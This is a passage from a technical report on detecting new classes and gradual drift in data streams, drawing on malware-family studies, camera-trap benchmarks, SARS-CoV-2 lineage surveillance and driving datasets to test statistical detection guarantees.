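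For the malware family, a paired monitor would raise an alarm against the fixed reference but not the rolling one, which points to slow change. This pattern wouldn't show whether the cause was a new family or something else, such as a gradual switch to a newer compiler. Rescoring stored programs from week 0 with the current software would at least rule out a change in the scanner.

Chongder's hardware experiment, which emulated 33 communication links on an IBM quantum processor, shows how much the fixed reference matters. In the planned analysis, every monitor raised alarms on links without an eavesdropper, because the reference was recorded while the processor was operating under different conditions. A second analysis, using a reference recorded under matching conditions, detected the eavesdropper in all 14 attacked cases and raised no alarms in 66 cases without one.

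The monitor also uses a physical model of the equipment to ignore changes that loss of light alone could explain. Malware analysts have no comparable model of how a family can change harmlessly.

### Studies of drift within malware families

Mishra and Stamp (2025), in *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware*, looked for drift in five families of Android malware, with 23,380 programs dated from 2008 to 2020. They treated each family separately:

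1. Sort the programs by date and divide them into batches of 50.
2. Combine each batch with the next one and group the 100 programs into clusters.
3. Calculate the average *silhouette coefficient*, which is higher when programs are close to others in their own cluster and far from those in the nearest other cluster.
4. Raise an alarm if this average differs by more than 0.05 from that of the previous pair of batches.

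To check the alarms, they trained classifiers to distinguish each family from another one. Classifiers trained only on the first batch did far worse than those retrained on every batch. Retraining only after an alarm cut the number of training rounds from 423 to 256 (39.48%) and lowered accuracy by less than 1% on average.

The poor results without retraining suggest that the families did change, but the evidence that the alarms identified the moments of change is much weaker. Apart from the first round for each family, the method triggered retraining at about 60% of the opportunities. Gower-Winter and colleagues point out that frequent alarms tend to improve accuracy because they keep the classifier up to date, whether or not the alarms are correct. Mishra and Stamp did not compare their method with 256 evenly spaced training rounds, which might have worked just as well.

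The earliest date in all five families is 29 February 2008, months before the first Android phone went on sale, so at least some of the dates are probably software defaults.

The method can miss a class that splits slowly, as can any method that uses a short rolling reference. It could even miss a fast change if the speed were constant, because neighbouring batches would then always be equally far apart and the silhouette coefficient would hardly change.

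*Detecting and Explaining Malware Family Evolution Using Rule-Based Drift Analysis* (Jurečková and Jureček, 2026) compares rules for recognising a malware family at two stages. An algorithm learned readable rules for each of six Windows families, such as a condition on a file's header, and then learned new rules from an "evolved" version of each family. The distance between two sets of rules is the share of programs on which they disagree, and a distance above a threshold counts as drift.

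The method gave the right answer in 92.08% of 480 trials. It made no errors on two families, Agensla and Mokes, but was wrong in 22.5% of the trials on DCRat. The rules also show which features changed, an advantage over a bare alarm.

However, the researchers made the evolved programs themselves rather than collecting later versions in the field. They used a tool that alters malware until a particular detector mistakes it for harmless software, and kept only the programs that fooled the detector. They also set the threshold halfway between the average distance within the original family and the average distance to the altered one. The 92.08% therefore measures how well the method recognises a sudden change of a kind already used to set the threshold. Jurečková and Jureček also mention a 2012 study of three real families, which found negligible drift in short sequences of program instructions.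 Whether a family appears to drift depends partly on which features researchers measure.

Both methods need to know which family each program belongs to. In the Android study, the labels came with the data. In deployment, a classifier or an analyst would assign them, and might give a different label to a program that had drifted far enough from its family. Jurečková and Jureček do not test programs from new or unknown families for drift, so their method would stop tracking a family's programs once they had changed enough to be labelled as new or unknown.

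### What can still be guaranteed

Analysts could restore a form of the recall guarantee by deciding when the malware family counts as new, for example once its average score has moved 3.3 standard deviations. At that point, the threshold from week 0 catches 95% of the family's programs, and it catches more if they move farther in the same direction. But this guarantee is easy to meet only because the definition excludes the first 165 weeks, when the programs were harder to detect.

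The alternative is to abandon the class boundary and guarantee only that a change in the data will be detected. Hinder and colleagues show that drift can be defined without classes, as statistical dependence between an item's time of arrival and its features. The change in the malware family's average was unmistakable by week 26, when the threshold still flagged only 13% of individual programs. A guarantee about the whole stream can therefore take effect years before one about individual aliens.

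Kuang and Xia prove such a guarantee for a fixed reference. If every item comes independently from the same distribution as the reference, their method has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, give a similar guarantee that also accounts for the chance that the reference is unrepresentative. They prove that the delay in detecting a sudden, large enough change grows only logarithmically with the time before the change. They prove no such bound for slow drift.

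Even with unlimited monitoring, the size of the reference limits what a method can detect. The user eventually learns the distribution of new items exactly, but learns nothing more about the old distribution. For bell-shaped scores, Kuang and Xia derive an upper limit on the chance of detection that applies to every method whose lifetime false-alarm guarantee holds for all distributions. If the malware family stopped changing after one week, 0.02 standard deviations from where it began, a method with 1,000 reference programs and a 5% false-alarm limit would have at most a 16% chance of ever detecting the change. Raising that maximum chance to 80% would take about 15,500 reference programs.

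Under these guarantees, any change, even a harmless one, is a reason for an alarm. Bücher, Dette and Heinrichs (2020), in *Are deviations in a gradually varying mean relevant?*, instead test whether a gradually changing average has moved more than a chosen tolerance from its starting value. Their test analyses a completed series, and its error rate is exact only as the length of the series tends to infinity.

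A user could base a promise on a simple weekly test. The test allows a tolerance of 0.25 standard deviations and raises an alarm when a week's average exceeds week 0's by more than the tolerance plus three standard errors, or about 0.38. While the family stays within the tolerance, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 7% a year. Once the family has moved 0.46 standard deviations, each weekly comparison has a 95% chance of raising an alarm. In the example, the family leaves the tolerance in week 13 and reaches 0.46 in week 23.

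This guarantee doesn't require anyone to decide when the new family began, but near-copies among the programs would cause extra false alarms, as repeated images do. The user also has to choose a tolerance that allows harmless changes without hiding important ones.

Gower-Winter and colleagues argue that detecting drift alone is of little use, because users can rarely verify that a drift occurred or tell from an alarm whether the change matters. In their tests on 11 data streams, ordinary classifiers that ignored drift alarms were often more accurate than those that responded to them. A user who wants to discover new classes has a different aim, though. An analyst who keeps the week-0 programs can also do some verification by comparing them with the programs that set off the alarm.

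A more serious limitation is that a guarantee about the average score covers only changes that shift that average. If a family splits into two branches whose scores move in opposite directions, the average may not change. Kuang and Xia simulated changes in the spread or shape of the scores that left their middle in place. A test for higher or lower scores almost never detected these changes within 1,000 items, while a test for changes in spread almost always did.

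Small branches can also go undetected. If 5% of the family moves two standard deviations away and the rest doesn't change, the average rises by only 0.1 standard deviations, well within the tolerance. Testing the programs individually doesn't help much. With a 10% false discovery rate target and a large calibration set, the Benjamini–Hochberg rule would find only about one in ten of the branch's programs.

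## What do wildlife records show about how new classes arrive?

The failures described so far matter more in practice if new classes are often rare, clustered or gradual. Dated wildlife records can help show how often they are. Camera traps, which are fixed cameras that take pictures when they detect movement, provide such records. Every picture has a time stamp, and people later identify the animal. A long record can show when a species first reached a site, how many pictures it appeared in and whether it came back the next year.

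Researchers usually publish these records as benchmarks for testing classifiers, and they choose which pictures to keep. A percentage in a benchmark may therefore reflect the animals or only the researchers' choices.

### 546 cameras, month by month

*Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (Jeon, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents StreamTrap, a benchmark of about 3.3 million images from 546 camera traps. More than a third of the cameras are in Serengeti National Park in Tanzania, and another quarter are in New Zealand. The researchers divide each camera's record into 30-day intervals and merge any interval with fewer than 200 images into a neighbouring one.

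At the average camera, the two most common species account for about 71% of the images. Together they appear in about 4,500 images, compared with about 49 for the two least common species.

The mix of species also changes from one interval to the next. Jeon and colleagues measure this by adding up the absolute changes in every species' share of the images between two neighbouring intervals, then averaging these totals over the whole record. The result is 0 if the shares never change and 2 if neighbouring intervals never have a species in common. It was 0.12 at one example camera and 0.77 at another, and the researchers write that a substantial fraction of cameras have very high values.

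This measure also gives an upper bound on the share of images that come from new species. Suppose a species absent in June supplies 10% of July's images. Its share rises by 10 percentage points and the other species' combined share falls by 10 points, so the shift is at least 0.2. The share of images from species absent in the previous interval is therefore at most half the shift, which averages 5.8% at the first camera and 38.6% at the second. These bounds also apply to species the camera has never photographed, since they are a subset of the absent species. The true share could be much lower, because changes in the shares of familiar species can also cause a large shift.

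One Serengeti camera, D03, recorded only 12 species over 36 intervals. At least one species appeared in the first interval, so at most 11 of the 35 later intervals can include a first appearance, and at least 24 had no new species. Many intervals without new species can exhaust the error budget of an online false-alarm rule.

The number of images is a poor guide to the number of species. A camera in Florida has 80,565 images of eight species, while one in the Serengeti has 7,750 images of 21.

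A test in Gabon comes closer to measuring the alien fraction, the share of items outside a classifier's list. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (Fergus, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers there tested a classifier on 23,868 images from 227 new camera stations, including images of species missing from the training data. It identified 90% of the images correctly. A classifier can't correctly name a species that isn't on its list, so if the researchers counted those images as errors, the alien fraction was at most 10%. It was presumably lower, because many of the errors would have been images of familiar species.

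### The filters that remove rare species

The two StreamTrap limits cover only the species left after filtering. Jeon and colleagues excluded every species with fewer than ten images in an interval because such small numbers make the results unstable. In an interval of 200 images, a species with nine images would be excluded even though it makes up 4.5% of the total.

A species that makes up one image in 1,000 would need an interval of about 10,000 images to pass the filter, but the average camera in StreamTrap has about 6,100 images in its whole record. The benchmark's main results therefore provide almost no evidence about aliens at α = 0.001. The filter also removes every species seen exactly once, which makes Good–Turing estimation useless within an interval.

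Other filters can remove new species too:

| What StreamTrap leaves out | How this can hide a new species |
|---|---|
| Cameras with 1,000 images or fewer, or with less than six months of data | Short records and quiet sites disappear |
| Images without an animal detected at more than 80% confidence | An unfamiliar, distant or half-hidden animal may not be detected |
| Images with more than one species | A new species next to a familiar one disappears |

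The last of these filters removes less than 2% of images. Together, the filters remove 80.1% of the original images and almost nine in ten cameras. Much of this loss is harmless, since about 42% of the original images contain no animal.

The loss of species is harder to assess. The Snapshot Serengeti data set falls from 61 classes to 45, and a data set from Idaho falls from 62 to 10. The ten-image rule can't be the only reason, because the researchers also kept only 15 of the 276 Idaho cameras and excluded images of people and vehicles.

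Fergus and colleagues instead balanced the training data for their detector of British wildlife, so most species have between 1,000 and 2,000 labelled examples. They warn that in ordinary camera-trap data, grey squirrels or rabbits can outnumber rarer species by orders of magnitude.

### What happens without a species list

StreamTrap's main tests also assume that the user knows in advance which species to expect at each camera. The classifier, BioCLIP 2, matches photographs to written species names and can distinguish more than 800,000 species. An expected species can therefore appear at a camera for the first time without being an alien in this report's sense.

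In an appendix, Jeon and colleagues relax both restrictions at ten randomly chosen cameras. In one test, they replace the local species list with all 1,096 classes in the benchmark. In the other, they keep the local list but add the rare species to the test images. The table gives accuracy averaged over species, so a rare species counts as much as a common one.

| Model | Main test | All 1,096 classes as options | Rare species included |
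|---|---|---|---|
| BioCLIP 2 without local training | 82.5% | 37.8% | 73.1% |
| Trained on all earlier intervals at the camera | 83.7% | 76.7% | 73.4% |
| Trained on every interval at the camera | 88.3% | 86.1% | 66.8% |

Without a local list, the untrained model often predicts species that live elsewhere. Local training largely fixes this because the model learns which animals are likely to appear. But the same training can make the model worse at recognising rare animals. When the researchers included rare species, the model trained on every interval dropped from first place to last. They suspect it had adapted too closely to the common species.

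Every animal in the middle test belongs to one of the 1,096 classes, although Jeon and colleagues call the test "open-set". It measures how often a model confuses species when it has more classes to choose from, not whether a detector would flag an animal outside the list.

### Models updated on past data

At 20 cameras chosen to cover a wide range of difficulty, Jeon and colleagues repeatedly retrained BioCLIP 2 on all the images labelled so far and tested it on the next interval. Ordinary retraining made the model worse at all 20 cameras, and average accuracy fell from 75.8% to 53.2%.

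Changes over time were only part of the cause. When the researchers trained a model on images from all the intervals, including those in the test, it still did worse than the original model at 214 of the 546 cameras. Most species had too few training images, and the common ones dominated.

A better method adjusts for the imbalance between species and changes only a small part of the model. With this method, average accuracy at the 20 cameras rose to 82.2% when the model was trained on past intervals, and to 90.4% when it was trained on all intervals. The 8.2-point gap roughly measures how much accuracy is lost without future data. It probably overstates the effect of changing conditions, because the second model was also trained on more images.

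Jeon and colleagues tested whether two warning signs that need no labels could predict when a model needs retraining: low confidence in the model's answers, and images that look unlike earlier ones. Each sign was right only 47–48% of the time, about as often as a coin toss. The researchers had selected the cases so that retraining helped in exactly half of them, so the test doesn't show how often retraining helps in the field.

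### Seasonal visitors and sudden arrivals

Some animals are new to a classifier only because its training images were taken in a different season. Fergus and colleagues put curlew chicks and adult curlews in separate classes. A classifier trained only on autumn and winter images would have no examples of chicks, so they would be aliens when they hatched in spring. If the developers then added images of them to the training data, the next year's chicks would be nominal items.

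StreamTrap contains indirect evidence of seasonal patterns. At 50 cameras, Jeon and colleagues compared the most recently trained model with whichever current or earlier model did best on the next interval. The most recent model averaged 79.8%, and the best one 86.1%. The researchers note that the next interval may resemble an earlier season more than the previous month. However, they chose the best model after seeing the test results, so some of the improvement is due to luck.

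Another experiment used eight cameras with more than a year of data. The researchers stopped training at different points in the record and tested each model on all the later intervals. A model with no local training scored 76.2%. Models trained on the first quarter, half and three quarters of the record scored 73.1%, 77.8% and 82.7%. The initial drop could be because a quarter of such a record may cover only one season, but the scores aren't strictly comparable because the test intervals differed.

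Neither experiment shows whether new species arrive suddenly or gradually. Thirty-day intervals are also too coarse to distinguish a herd that arrives overnight from one that builds up over three weeks. Even a species that appears suddenly in the images may not have just arrived, since an animal can live nearby for months before it walks past the camera.

### New species by design

*Novel Snapshot Serengeti*, a benchmark described in Tematelewo's 2024 dissertation, directly tests the detection of new species. It contains 163,560 images from the Snapshot Serengeti cameras. The training images show ten kinds of animal, including zebras, wildebeest, elephants and lionesses. Fifteen other kinds, including buffalo, cheetahs and baboons, serve as new species. The designers chose the two groups so that each included grazers, predators and scavengers.

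The "new" species were already in the original records. They count as aliens because the benchmark's designers left them out of the training data, so the benchmark can't show when or how often a new species reaches the park.

The benchmark also includes other kinds of novelty, such as unfamiliar activities, new combinations of known species and images taken at night. The designers added artificial snow and fog to some pictures. About 75% of the test images are novel, which again reflects how the designers built the collection.

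Each trial has three stages:

1. The system sees 500 images with no novelty.
2. It then sees 1,500 images, of which a fixed share are novel. Nobody tells it when this stage begins. It can ask for the correct labels of up to five images in every batch of ten.
3. Finally, it takes a test of 1,000 images with the same share of novelty.

In the reported tests, this share was 40%, so with new species the alien fraction jumps from zero to 40% and stays there. Tematelewo writes that novelty is "relatively rare in real applications", so 40% is not meant as an estimate for the field.

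The benchmark's own detection system compares the anomaly scores of the latest 40 images with those of the first 300, and begins requesting labels only after an alarm. In the new-species trial, it made 720 of the 750 possible requests, so the alarm came about 60 images after the new species appeared. About 24 of those images would have contained a new species. Like OWADD, the system would be less reliable with a much smaller alien fraction, because at 1% about two in three groups of 40 images would contain no alien.

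The system also raised a false alarm in the one trial without novelty. Its designers had set the threshold to allow a false alarm in 10% of such trials, but one trial is too few to tell whether it kept to that rate.

Detecting the change did little to help the system recognise the new animals. After it had learned from the labels, its F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, from 0 to 1) averaged 0.07 for new species. Tematelewo attributes the low score to a "total failure" on the rare new species.

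Filtering makes the benchmark easier in some ways. The designers checked the volunteers' counts with an animal detector and discarded many images of mixed groups when the two disagreed. They also removed pictures in which a new animal was mostly hidden.

Insect tests can have the same limitation. Lytle and colleagues chose how many alien images to add to BugID's test, so the fraction of alien images does not measure how common those invertebrates are in streams. To measure their actual share and how it changes, experts would have to inspect random samples and record when and where each specimen was caught. The same applies to plankton, where a bloom can fill days of images with one species.

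### One animal, many images

A single animal can produce many nearly identical images. The cameras in StreamTrap take from three to more than ten pictures each time something sets them off, usually within a few seconds. If a detector always catches either all the pictures in a burst of ten or none of them, the design effect is ten.

This can distort the ten-image rule. A species can pass because a single animal triggered a ten-picture burst. A species photographed three times on each of three days has only nine pictures, so the researchers set it aside, even though it provides more independent evidence.

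Repeated images can also inflate the measured shift between intervals. Suppose two species are equally common at a site and nothing changes. With 200 independent images in each interval, chance alone produces an average shift of about 0.08. If the 200 images come from 20 bursts of ten, the average rises to about 0.25, twice the value at the example camera with the smaller shift.

Jeon and colleagues keep each burst together when they divide images into training and test sets, but count every image separately in the results. Even whole bursts may not be independent. Novel Snapshot Serengeti has 1,626 images of resting lionesses and only one of a lioness eating. At three images per burst, the resting images come from at least 542 bursts, but one lioness lying in front of a camera could easily have triggered many of them.

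Keeping bursts together also showed how unevenly conditions are spread. At six cameras, a model trained on every interval did more than ten percentage points worse than the original BioCLIP 2. The researchers traced this to differences between the training and test images. For example, one set might be mostly daytime images and the other mostly night-time.

Collecting more images does not easily make up for this. Fergus and colleagues report that their earlier platform, Conservation AI, processed about four million images a week at its peak. At that rate, it would take almost 17 years to collect the 3.5 billion items that the recall guarantee requires in each sample at α = 0.001, and about 50 years if every three images counted as one independent item.

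Different species can also arrive together. In Novel Snapshot Serengeti, about two thirds of the images with two known species show zebras with wildebeest, partly because both animals are common. If wildebeest were missing from the training data and their herds mixed or travelled with zebras, their arrival could also bring an unusual number of zebras. The false-alarm guarantee requires nominal items to be exchangeable with the calibration set, and in that case they would not be. If zebras tended to have higher anomaly scores than other familiar animals, the detector could raise too many false alarms just when the wildebeest appeared.

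## What do malware, disease and driving records show?

Malware records, unlike most camera-trap records, often show when a class first appeared. Shared databases log when someone first submitted each suspicious program, and analysts sort the malicious ones into families. If a classifier is trained on the families known in a given year, every program from a later family is an alien.

In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) assembled about a million Android programs from 2013 to 2025, except 2015, for which they had no usable records. They counted a program as malicious if at least four antivirus engines flagged it and as harmless if none did, and discarded the rest. This gave them 369,906 malicious programs. They then used AVClass2, a tool that compares the engines' labels, to give most of these programs a family name.

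### New families every year

| Year | Malicious programs | New families | Families from earlier years | Share of programs marked "singleton" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 44,383 | 213 | 0 | 3% |
| 2014 | 45,756 | 91 | 140 | 5% |
| 2016 | 45,134 | 179 | 196 | 13% |
| 2017 | 21,359 | 88 | 119 | 42% |
| 2018 | 39,350 | 153 | 220 | 52% |
| 2019 | 41,585 | 259 | 376 | 45% |
| 2020 | 46,355 | 141 | 447 | 66% |
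| 2021 | 35,627 | 43 | 252 | 84% |
| 2022 | 41,648 | 161 | 490 | 60% |
| 2023 | 7,892 | 37 | 187 | 75% |
| 2024 | 794 | 14 | 50 | 79% |
| 2025 | 23 | 1 | 7 | 61% |

The collection contains 1,380 families. Those from 2013 count as new only because the record starts that year, but at least one new family appeared in every later year, even 2025, which has only 23 malicious programs. From 2014 to 2019, new families made up 39% to 48% of the families found each year. From 2020 on, they made up a quarter or less, partly because the list of earlier families kept growing.

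The recall guarantee assumes that aliens keep coming from one distribution. A user who set a threshold using the aliens from 2014 would have encountered 179 more families in 2016. Their anomaly scores might resemble those of the earlier aliens, but the guarantee does not ensure this.

Most families are very rare. The 100 largest average 1,984 programs each, or about 198,000 together. The other 1,280 families have about 18,000 named programs between them, an average of 14 each over the whole record. A family of that size accounts for about one in 26,000 malicious programs. If its programs arrived evenly, even the largest yearly sample would contain only one or two of them.

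Only ten of the 1,380 malware families appear in every year from 2013 to 2024. Most of the 1,380 first appeared after 2013, but the ten are still only 5% of the 213 families present that year.

Other malware families disappear and come back. The 2022 sample includes 490 families from earlier years, but the 2021 sample has only 295 families, so at least 195 were absent from the 2021 sample and returned in 2022. Some of them may have been active in 2021 but missed, because AVClass2 assigned family names to only about 5,600 programs that year, compared with 16,700 in 2022.

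### Balanced samples hide the true shares

These are counts of families. Haque and colleagues do not report how many programs each year came from new families, so the table doesn't give α.

Their sampling would distort α in any case. They aimed for 50,000 malicious and 50,000 harmless programs a year, to give classifiers plenty of varied malware to learn from. Some earlier researchers used nine harmless programs for every malicious one. If new families make up a tenth of all malware, α is 5% in a balanced sample but 1% in a stream with the nine-to-one ratio. Under the theorem of Liu and colleagues, the lower α requires a sample about 26 times as large.

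The yearly totals don't show whether malware is growing or shrinking, either. Haque and colleagues found only 23 malicious programs for 2025 because the database had few recent samples that met the four-engine rule.

### Programs without a family

AVClass2 marked 150,604 programs, or 41% of the malware, as singletons. Haque and colleagues describe a singleton in their introduction as a program without a family label, but in an appendix as the only member of its family.

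The estimate of the missing mass depends on which of these definitions is used. If every singleton is a family of one, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next malicious program belongs to a new family is 41%, or 84% using the 2021 sample alone. If singletons merely lack a label, many could belong to known families, and the estimate is meaningless.

*AndroTruth* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller collection of 8,172 malicious Android programs from 187 families, using only family names that human experts had published in technical reports. AVClass2 marked 722 of the programs as singletons. Only 91 families have fewer than ten programs, so at most 91 of the 722 could be the sole member of their family, and at least 631 shared a family with another program in the collection.

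At least 87% of those singletons were therefore programs that the tool had failed to label. The proportion may be lower in LAMDA, which contains more obscure malware than expert reports cover, but its 150,604 singletons still can't be assumed to be that many new families.

The names are also unreliable. When AVClass2 did name a family, the name differed from the experts' for 42.5% of programs. It labeled 75 Godfather programs as Cerberus, an older family from which Godfather descends, and errors like this hide new families. It also labeled 224 CarbonSteal programs "Mlasdl", an error that can add a family that doesn't exist. The count of 1,380 could therefore be too high or too low.

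### Testing on later malware

Haque and colleagues trained several detectors to separate malware from harmless software, using programs from 2013 and 2014. The table shows the F1 scores and error rates of LightGBM, which combines many decision trees.

| Test programs | F1 score | Malware missed | Harmless programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final months of 2013 and 2014 | 97.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
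| 2016–2017 | 59.5% | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 47.2% | 64.1% | 1.3% |

Over time, the detector missed far more malware but flagged fewer harmless programs, so a user who monitored only false alarms would not have noticed the problem.

Performance fell sharply between 2016 and 2017, but was better from 2019 to 2022 than in 2018. The averages give each year the same weight, so the 23 malicious programs from 2025 count as much as the 46,355 from 2020. On API Graph, an older collection, the F1 score fell from 86.0% to 66.8% and then stayed at about 68%.

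These tests mix two causes, because later malware includes both new families and changed versions of old ones. To separate them, Bai and colleagues trained two family classifiers on all the programs from before a cut-off year, then divided the later programs by whether their family had appeared in training.

| First test year | Later programs from known families | Later programs from new families | Share from new families |
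|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 791 | 2,896 | 79% |
| 2021 | 2,163 | 885 | 29% |
| 2022 | 1,861 | 546 | 23% |

The last column shows α for a stream that contains only malware. Including the 2020 programs in the training data cuts α from 79% to 29%, because 29 families that first appeared that year supplied 2,011 programs. A user who estimated α for one version of the classifier could not reuse that estimate a year later.

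The shares also depend on what experts chose to publish. The collection draws on 276 reports, and one company, Zimperium, contributed 2,370 programs from only 15 families. A single report with a long list of samples can change α considerably.

Neither classifier could reject an unfamiliar program, so both assigned every program from a new family to a known one. With 2020 as the first test year, one classifier put 41% of these programs in a single known family. An analyst relying on it would have seen that family appear to grow suddenly.

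Later programs from known families were also hard to recognise. Both classifiers were about 97% accurate when Bai and colleagues split the programs at random, but between 8% and 33% accurate on later programs from known families. Some families may have had few programs before the cut-off and many after it, which would explain part of the drop. The researchers did not measure anomaly scores, but nominal items that change this much are unlikely to be exchangeable with an old calibration set. Without exchangeability, the false-alarm guarantee would fail too.

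### Do malware families arrive in bursts?

Streams of malware contain bursts called campaigns, when one family is unusually active. The clearest example in AndroTruth is Godfather, the largest family, with 1,173 programs. Bai and colleagues attribute much of a peak in 2023 to it.

Godfather first appeared at least two years before its peak. The families that first appeared in 2021 or later have only 885 programs in total, so Godfather, with 1,173, must have appeared by the end of 2020. An early sample could have contained Godfather and still been a poor guide to how common it would become.

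Expert labels often arrive too late to help with such a family. Bai and colleagues found that the expert report about a program came at most 90 days after its first submission for 29% of programs, and more than a year after for 28%.

In *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations*, Kalný, Jureček and Stamp (2026) looked for campaigns in a collection of Windows malware. They took the six largest families, each with between 25,296 and 174,466 programs, and grouped each family's programs by date with two clustering methods.

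Neither method shows that bursts occurred. One always divides a family's history into four groups, even if its programs arrive at a constant rate. The other identifies dense periods, in which a program has at least 500 others within four days of it. The largest family, Berbew, would meet that condition without any bursts, because any eight-day period would contain about 3,800 of its programs if they were spread evenly over a year.

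Gaps between dense periods would be better evidence, but Kalný and colleagues do not report the number, length or size of the campaigns they found. They tested whether campaigns are better units than calendar periods for tracking changes in a family, and found that they aren't. When they trained classifiers to tell pairs of families apart, their best measure of change had an average correlation of 0.42 with later changes in accuracy over two-month periods, but below 0.10 when they used campaigns instead. A small number of campaigns per family may partly explain the low correlation, so this isn't evidence against bursts either.

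### How virus lineages grow

Surveillance of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, provides much better evidence of gradual growth. Laboratories sequence the virus from some people who test positive and assign each sample to a lineage, a branch of the virus's family tree. A new lineage descends from a known one but counts as a separate class once experts name it.

*Surveillance of SARS-CoV-2 variants in Henan, China from 2023 to 2024* records six lineages that appeared within about a year:

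| Lineage | First detected | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| XBB | 6 March 2023 | 74% of samples in the week of 24 April |
| BA.2.75 | 17 March 2023 | Never reached 5%; last detected on 24 August |
| XBL | 28 March 2023 | Two cases in total |
| XDB | 18 July 2023 | One case |
| BA.2.86 | 19 December 2023 | 57% of samples in the week of 29 January 2024 |
| XDP | 27 February 2024 | One case by mid-March, when the record ends |

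Two of the six became dominant within about seven weeks. The others stayed rare, and three of them appeared only once or twice. A mixture sample collected in March and April 2023 would have had no single α, because XBB rose from almost nothing to three quarters of cases in that time.

Viral lineages can also stay rare for months before they grow. *Early Detection and Surveillance of the SARS-CoV-2 Variant BA.3.2* (Shakya, Ma and colleagues, 2026) traces a lineage first known from a sample collected in South Africa in November 2024. Detections remained infrequent until September 2025. By January 2026, BA.3.2 accounted for about 30% of sequences in Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands.

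A change detector tuned to steady growth from the first case would have predicted a much faster rise. A user who saw BA.3.2 fail to spread for nine months might have wrongly concluded that it would remain negligible.

BA.3.2's share depended heavily on location. While it was reaching 30% in those three countries, it made up five of 2,579 sequences (0.19%) in the US national surveillance programme. An α estimated from the European data would have been about 150 times too high for the United States.

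A more recent example shows how uncertain an early growth rate can be. According to Public Health Ontario's *SARS-CoV-2 Genomic Surveillance in Ontario* (2026), the share of the PJ.2.1 lineage rose from 3.1% to 13.0% between two successive four-week periods in the summer of 2026. If growth was steady, the lineage's odds (its cases divided by all other cases) doubled about every 13 days.

But 3.1% was only three cases out of 97, so the true share could have been anywhere from 0.6% to 8.8%. That range corresponds to doubling times from six days to more than six weeks. The growth did continue, at least elsewhere. *A new Covid-19 variant is driving up cases in the US* (Goodman, 2026) reported that by 2 December PJ.2.1 was the leading variant in the United States.

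### How much sequencing a new lineage requires

A laboratory can recognise a new lineage from a single good sequence, so it needs far less data than a detector that uses only anomaly scores. *Sample size calculations for pathogen variant surveillance* (Wohl, Lee and colleagues, 2023) shows how to calculate the number of sequences needed. For a 95% chance of including a lineage that makes up 2% of infections, a laboratory needs 149 random sequences, close to the rule of three's estimate of 150 (3/0.02). Ontario's 97 sequences were enough to reveal a lineage at about 3%, roughly the level of PJ.2.1.

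A lineage can be easier to find than its true share would imply if the people it infects carry more virus, because tests detect them more often and their samples are more often good enough to sequence. In an example from Wohl and colleagues, a lineage with a true share of 2% makes up 2.7% of usable samples, and 109 sequences are enough to detect it. A milder lineage could be harder to find because fewer people would seek a test.

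For continuous surveillance, the number of sequences required depends on how fast the lineage grows. Wohl and colleagues consider a lineage that starts at one in 10,000 infections and grows at a rate of 0.1 per day, so its share doubles about every seven days at first. A 95% chance of detecting it within 30 days, when its share reaches 0.2%, requires 1,106 sequences a week. Detecting it before its share passes 1%, on day 47, requires 196 a week.

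Because the lineage grows exponentially, halving the number of sequences to 98 a week delays detection by only about one doubling time, or seven days. By then the lineage has reached about 2%.

The calculation gives the day someone collects the first sample of the lineage, but the result comes later. CDC's *Reported global detections of the SARS-CoV-2 BA.3.2 variant* lists the delay for each country's first detection. South Africa's first sample took 106 days to become public, Mozambique's took 123 and Slovenia's took three. Shakya and colleagues give a median delay of 18 days. In that time, a lineage that grows at 0.1 per day rises from 1% to almost 6%.

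### Clustered samples and too few tests

Wohl and colleagues assume that the sequenced samples represent the whole infected population. But samples often come from a few hospitals, and patients at the same hospital may have caught the virus from each other.

Suppose sequences come in groups of ten from the same outbreak, and all ten always belong to the same lineage. Then 196 sequences a week give only about 20 independent chances to detect a lineage. If the lineage grows at 0.1 per day, this delays meeting the detection target by about 23 days, by which time the lineage has reached about 10% instead of 1%.

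In *SARS-CoV-2 diagnostic testing rates determine the sensitivity of genomic surveillance programs*, Han, Toporowski and colleagues (2023) studied this problem by simulating epidemics in a population of one million, modelled on Zambia. They introduced a new variant alongside an established one and varied the number of tests, the share of positive samples sequenced and the number of hospitals that supplied those samples.

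Sampling from the whole population worked best, and sampling from every major hospital came close. Detection slowed as fewer hospitals took part, and was slowest with only one. Published recommendations on sample size, including the method of Wohl and colleagues, missed their detection targets when testing was scarce. Han and colleagues conclude that low testing and uneven sampling together delay detection by weeks to months.

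The number of tests often mattered more than the amount of sequencing. Low- and middle-income countries averaged 27 tests per 100,000 people a day. Raising this to 100 produced the first sample of the variant at least a week earlier. Sequencing more than about 10% of positive samples saved little more time.

Clustering also made estimates of the variant's share less accurate, and more sequencing at the same few hospitals hardly helped. A larger sample reduces random error, but it still leaves out people from towns those hospitals don't serve.

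A wave of familiar infections can also delay detection of a new variant. At the lowest testing rate, detection took about a week longer if 10% of the population already had the older variant than if 1% did, because the familiar cases used up most of the tests. Similarly, a burst of nominal items could delay the discovery of aliens wherever experts can inspect only a fixed number of items a day.

Wastewater avoids part of this problem because one sample combines the virus from many people, including those who never take a test. Shakya and colleagues report that, by 11 February 2026, BA.3.2 had been found in 132 wastewater samples from 25 US states and in five patients. The first wastewater result became public on 20 November 2025, more than six weeks before the first result from a patient.

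### Rare situations on the road

Driving data can contain many unusual events and still give no estimate of α. In 2025 Waymo, a company that operates driverless taxis, released a dataset of "long-tail" scenarios, meaning situations that cars rarely encounter. These scenarios help developers test a car, but their share of the dataset depends on how the designers chose them. Calculating their share of ordinary driving requires knowing the total distance or time they were chosen from.

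A rare scenario doesn't always contain an alien, either. A pedestrian on a motorway is unusual, but "pedestrian" is a familiar class. To estimate α, developers would have to count objects outside the training classes on randomly chosen journeys.

They would also have to count encounters separately from images. If a car follows an unfamiliar vehicle for 30 seconds and its camera takes ten pictures a second, it records 300 images of one object. In a recall test, those images count as roughly one of the 59 independent examples needed for each class.

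### How often the assumptions fail

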